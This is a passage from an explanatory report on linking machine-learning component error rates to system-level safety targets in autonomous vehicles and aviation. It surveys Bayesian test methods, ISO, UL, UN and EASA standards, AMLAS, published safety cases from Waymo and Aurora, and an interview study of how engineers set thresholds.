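Direct evidence can also support a linking argument instead of replacing it. A safety performance indicator is a measurement attached to a claim in the safety case. It is used during operation to check whether the claim and its assumptions still hold. In the ISCaP case study, indicators could track how often the detector loses a stopped vehicle for 14 frames or more, and how often the car meets one, which the researchers assumed was every 500 metres.

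Developers get answers from such indicators much sooner than from crash counts. The case study's limit was one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. At 80 approaches an hour, 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would make 800,000 approaches daily. If dangerous sequences occurred exactly at the limit, the developers would see about 80 on the first day, most of them harmless in practice. If they saw 800, they would know the safety argument was wrong.

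*Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) discusses a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Safety engineers would like to monitor the probability of a missed detection, but they can't measure it directly while the car is driving, because the car doesn't register the objects it misses. The engineers who know the detector may suggest substitutes, such as how much several versions of the network disagree, or the weather, time of day and speed, which are known to affect detection.

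A substitute such as agreement between networks needs its own evidence, because networks that share a blind spot will agree even when they are wrong. Developers can check detections more reliably afterwards, using recordings. Once the car has detected a stopped vehicle from 15 metres away, they can count the earlier frames in which it should have detected that vehicle. This count still omits any vehicle the car never detected, unless another sensor or a collision reveals it.

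Waymo's handling of the school buses shows the value and limits of such monitoring. Engineers noticed in October 2025 that its cars were passing stopped buses more often, and traced this to the new release without waiting for a collision. They could tell from the count that something was wrong, but not whether the fix would cover every cause.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Littlewood and Strigini's formula assumes that nobody knows anything about the system before the test. Developers usually know something, from component tests or the record of an earlier version, and Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the test results. The usual Bayesian methods require a probability for every possible failure rate, which no engineer can honestly supply. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London developed, requires much less prior information.

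Engineers might say only that they are 90% confident the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. Many sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence after the test. Call the engineers' confidence θ, the low rate they believe in ε, and the rate they have to stay below *p*. In the worst case, the true rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise just above *p*. After *n* miles without a death, their confidence that the rate is at most *p* is at least

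θ*e*^(−ε*n*) ÷ [θ*e*^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)*e*^(−*pn*)]

With *p* at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε at a tenth of that, the formula gives these distances:

| Confidence before the test | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Good earlier evidence can therefore shorten the test to just over a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. With weak earlier evidence, the test must be longer than theirs, because the formula gives the probability that the claim is true, which their method does not.

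If somebody dies, in the worst case no confidence is left that the rate is low enough. This is because the engineers' statement is compatible with a belief that the rate is either exactly zero or too high, and one death rules out zero. Zhao, Robu and colleagues, who applied the method to road testing in 2019, avoided this problem by also assuming a minimum rate that no car could beat.

The conclusion then depends on whether the engineers' 90% confidence is justified. They can't base it on the test miles, because that would count those miles twice. They could base it on a linking argument, but ISCaP's results for a single situation ranged from hours to millions of hours between crashes, which is too wide a range to support 90% confidence. They could also base it on the record of an earlier version, if the developers can show that the record is still relevant after the update. Before the August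 2025 release, a developer might easily have assumed that a new way of predicting traffic wouldn't affect how long a car waits for a school bus.

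## What do standards, regulators and developers ask for?

A new car or aircraft has no accident record when its maker seeks approval, so regulators have to judge the maker's argument that it is safe. Most standards and rules require developers to justify the link between a learned component's performance and the system's safety, but don't explain how to derive that link. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to offering a method.

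| Document | Version or status | What it provides for the link |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (cars) | Second edition, 2018 | Failure-rate targets, for hardware only |
| ISO 21448 (cars) | 2022 | An example formula that ends at the car's behaviour |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (cars) | 2024 | A demand for justified, measurable requirements |
| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | Third edition, 2023 | A demand for a safety case, with a long list of topics |
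| UN Regulation No. 185 (automated driving) | Adopted June 2026 | A demand for a safety case |
| EASA concept paper (aviation) | Issue 02, 2024; Issue 03 proposed in 2026 | An example method in nine steps |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (aviation) | Draft | Performance thresholds that come from system-level work |
| AMLAS (any industry) | 2021 | A process that starts from given system requirements |

### Road vehicles

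ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, covers hazards that arise from malfunctions. Developers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily people could avoid it. A linking argument needs much the same information, but ISO 26262 combines the ratings into a letter from A to D, with D the strictest. At level D, the target for random hardware faults is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. For software, the standard sets no target failure rate, and the letter determines which design and testing methods developers should use.

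A detector that misses a pedestrian usually hasn't malfunctioned, so the miss falls under ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Developers have to decide how much risk is acceptable and show that the remaining risk is lower. An annex gives an example of the arithmetic:

permitted rate of dangerous behaviour = acceptable rate of harm ÷ (chance that somebody is exposed × chance that nobody avoids the accident × chance of serious harm)

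Suppose developers will accept one serious injury from ghost braking in 100 million hours of driving. Another vehicle is close behind 5% of the time, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those cases, and 1% of the collisions cause a serious injury. Multiplied together, these rates mean that one ghost braking event in 20,000 causes a serious injury, so the car can brake without cause at most once every 5,000 hours. By the rule for tests without failures, 15,000 hours of driving without ghost braking would support that limit.

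The formula has the same form as the four-probability model that Yu, Wang and colleagues used for missed vehicles. It sets a limit on the car's behaviour, and developers need their own method to turn one ghost braking in 5,000 hours into a limit on false positives per image.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) still describes this one as an emerging standard. It requires developers to turn the safety requirements for an AI system into measurable ones and support them with an argument and evidence. It does not set a required recall for pedestrian detectors.

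UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product. It lists many hazards and pitfalls that the safety case should address, and requires safety performance indicators to check the case's claims once the product is in use. It sets no pass mark for driving performance. An assessor could use it to object that a safety case has no argument linking component error rates to system safety, but not to look up what recall a detector needs.

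The newest of these documents is the United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, which the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185. Manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. The regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, as Japan's representative explains in the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A parallel "global technical regulation" takes the same approach, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that it doesn't prescribe a single performance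 metric.

It makes sense not to prescribe a number, because any fixed value would be too strict for one system or far too lax for another. A recall of 90% is enough, at least in theory, for Pai's runway-sign detector, but far too low for the motorway car that Oboril and colleagues modelled. Without a fixed number, though, two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same argument. The UN group is preparing a guidance document to make authorities' decisions more consistent. The draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) covers the safety case requirements but adds no new obligations.

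### Why aviation treats hardware and software differently

In aviation, the severity of a failure determines both how rare it must be and how rigorously engineers must develop the software involved:

| Severity of the failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Usual development level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C |
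| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D |

Engineers apply the rates to hardware because parts wear out and break at random, and they can measure how often this happens by watching many identical parts. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are design mistakes that exist in every copy from the start and cause the same failure whenever the triggering input occurs. Engineers would rather find and remove such a mistake than estimate how often it will cause a failure. Butler and Finelli also showed that engineers couldn't confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing.

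The development levels therefore specify work instead of a failure rate. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. For instance, engineers have to trace the code back to the requirements it implements, and a reviewer can ask why any line is there.

SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many aviation standards, have a joint committee on machine learning. In its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee explains that a neural network's detailed design comes from training, so engineers can't trace it directly to what the system is supposed to do.

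Rigorous development is also weaker evidence of how well a learned component will perform than it is for ordinary software. Two teams could follow the same process equally well and end up with detectors that miss 5% and 15% of signs, without either team making a mistake that a reviewer could find. Pai therefore expects future rules to require both a development level and a share of the numerical safety target for learned components.

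### EASA's nine steps

EASA takes this double approach in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which dates from March 2024. If a safety assessment needs numbers, the component's performance metrics should provide a conservative estimate of how likely each kind of failure is. The paper gives an example of how to get there:

1. Describe the model's inputs and outputs, and any conventional processing before and after it.
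2. List the ways the component can fail.
3. Choose metrics and provisional thresholds.
4. Work out how the metrics translate into a probability of failure.
5. Estimate how much worse the model could do on new data than on the data used to develop it, and add a margin for this.
6. Recalculate the probability of failure with the margin.
7. Work out how later processing changes that probability.
8. Find the conditions in which errors are unusually common, and deal with them.
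9. Derive the final safety requirements.

Suppose a version of the runway-sign detector misses 8% of the images used in development. If its developers can show that the miss rate will be at most two percentage points higher in use, they enter 10% at step 6. The six-out-of-twelve rule then reduces this from 10% of images to one in 20,000 signs at step 7, provided the misses are independent.

EASA doesn't explain how to carry out the two hardest steps, the fourth and the seventh. Developers have to work out for themselves how to convert errors per image into failures per hour, and what formula to use for a run of correlated images. EASA concedes in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to those in safety analysis is "challenging" and needs more research. It also warns that the error estimates at step 5 are averages, which can hide the detector's consistent failure to recognise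 particular signs. Step 8 would reveal this failure only if the data included some of those signs.

EASA wants developers to check that the errors of duplicated components are uncorrelated. This is the right thing to check, but Gottschalk and colleagues found that doing so can take about as much data as testing the combined system.

At first, EASA will not accept learned components that contain items at level A or B. It cites a lack of operating experience and of accepted ways to meet some of the strictest objectives. The restriction also means that these components don't have to meet the failure rates that are hardest to test. Demonstrating the level C rate at 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours without a failure, compared with three billion for level A.

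Developers should decide in advance which data to record once the system is approved and in service, and set target values and thresholds for checking that their design assumptions still hold. EASA suggests using these data to update the original safety assessment.

The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still being developed. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, published on 10 November 2025, and a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026. Issue 03 extends the concept paper to more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and to operations in which the human user may not be present. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August. In the conference paper, EASA asks for "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment" and suggests that authorities question applicants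 about it, but doesn't say what would count as a good answer.

### The joint aviation standard

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a standard (SAE's ARP6983, EUROCAE's ED-324) for developing aircraft and air traffic systems that contain machine learning. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

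The first issue will cover only models at level C or below that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. According to the committee's slides, a deployed model is software, and is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". The slides also equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and acceptance of some errors.

These statements are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its performance requirement. If the requirement is 90% recall, a detector with 92% recall is correct, and the signs it misses are not defects. The safety argument then depends on whether 90% was the right threshold. The committee leaves that to system-level requirements and says it doesn't want to disturb the existing system-level standards, but no one has ever had to use those standards to set a recall threshold.

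Worked examples could help fill the gap. The committee planned to publish a set of use cases in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now gives a target of 30 June 2027.

### AMLAS

Many published safety cases for learned components follow AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It divides the work into six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements for the component, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it in the system. For each stage, AMLAS lists the evidence to produce and provides a reusable pattern for that part of the safety argument.

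AMLAS starts from safety requirements that a separate assessment has already set for the system. In the first stage, developers take these requirements, along with descriptions of the system and its environment, and allocate some of the requirements to the learned component. In the second stage, they translate the allocated requirements into testable ones, such as a minimum recall. They have to justify the translation, but AMLAS doesn't supply a calculation for it.

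A system requirement that missed pedestrians may cause at most one collision in a million hours gives developers a starting point for calculating acceptable component error rates. SMIRK's safety case, which follows AMLAS, instead requires that the car shall brake when a collision is imminent, so the developers had to get the number from somewhere else. They based the 93% accuracy limit on an example in the AMLAS guidance that was only meant to show what such a limit looks like.

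This division of labour is defensible, because a method for assuring neural networks can't contain a hazard analysis for every car, drone and scanner. In 2022, York's researchers published separate guidance, called SACE, for the whole autonomous system. Developers who use only AMLAS can produce excellent evidence that a detector meets a threshold without showing that the threshold makes the car safe.

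### What Waymo and Aurora publish

In 2023, Waymo published a paper on how it builds its safety case. The top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo looks for hazards in the design of the system, in how the car drives and in how the service operates. Some of its criteria apply to individual events and others to aggregate measures, such as the expected rate of collisions. The paper does not present the finished safety case.

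Waymo's published performance figures are for the whole car. For example, one comparison, which doesn't involve a detector threshold, is between its software and a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the road. In simulations of real fatal crashes in which the car had to respond to somebody else's mistake, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

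Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, released its safety case framework in 2021 as a tree of claims. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and the company is trustworthy. A pedestrian detector would belong mainly under "proficient". The public tree doesn't include the evidence for the claims or a limit on missed detections.

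Before launching driverless trucks in Texas in 2025, Aurora also reported the percentage of its safety case it had completed. This showed investors how close the launch was. But like a count of resolved defeaters, it doesn't measure risk, since the last few per cent could contain the hardest claims.

Neither company has published a component threshold together with its derivation from a safety target. This is understandable, because such numbers could reveal design details and might be out of date after the next software release. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has a convincing argument linking component error rates to system safety, has a weak one, or relies on whole-vehicle tests instead.

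### How engineers set thresholds in practice

In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) studied what happens when requirements for perception systems keep changing. Between March and June 2025, they interviewed 13 practitioners, mostly from carmakers and their suppliers, and three researchers.

Saeeda and Abraham found that accuracy thresholds and acceptable margins of uncertainty often lag behind the software. Developers retrain a model or add a function, such as predicting where a pedestrian will go, but the written requirement still describes the old version. New sensors create the same problem, since a camera with a different range or field of view changes assumptions in many other requirements. If developers postpone updating the requirements, they may test the new system against limits meant for the old one. Saeeda and Abraham call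 this backlog requirements debt.

The official documents mostly assume that developers set a threshold and then test against it. A machine-learning engineer from the former robotaxi company Cruise described a more flexible rule, under which a new version can do worse at something only if an improvement in something "that may be more important" justifies it.

This is sensible, but deciding what is more important takes a linking argument. Suppose a new detector misses 3% of pedestrians in rain instead of 2%, and 5% of cyclists at night instead of 10%. The average of the two miss rates falls from 6% to 4%. But if the cars meet 1,000 pedestrians in rain for every 100 cyclists at night, total misses rise from 30 to 35. The new detector could still be safer if the cyclists are more often in the car's path, and an engineer can't judge that from the miss rates alone.

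A solution architect at Volvo described a more cautious approach: calculate accuracy in each scenario and use the lowest result. Developers then don't need to know how common each scenario is, but the result depends on how finely they divide the scenarios. For example, the single missed truck on a foggy night in Herd and colleagues' data would reduce the detector's recall for trucks to zero.

Risk analysis also gives different scores as tools and methods develop, and testing then has to adapt, according to a software engineer at Univrses, a Swedish computer vision company. A threshold can therefore become outdated even if the detector and the road stay the same.

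The study doesn't report any thresholds, and many of its findings rest on one or two quotations. It also doesn't show how common these practices are, because the researchers chose participants for their expertise and concentrated on the Swedish car industry. It recommends keeping a register of overdue checks and updating the safety case whenever developers retrain the model. For a detector's miss limit, that would mean recording the exposure figures, braking distances and tracker settings behind it, so that somebody recalculates the limit when any of them changes.
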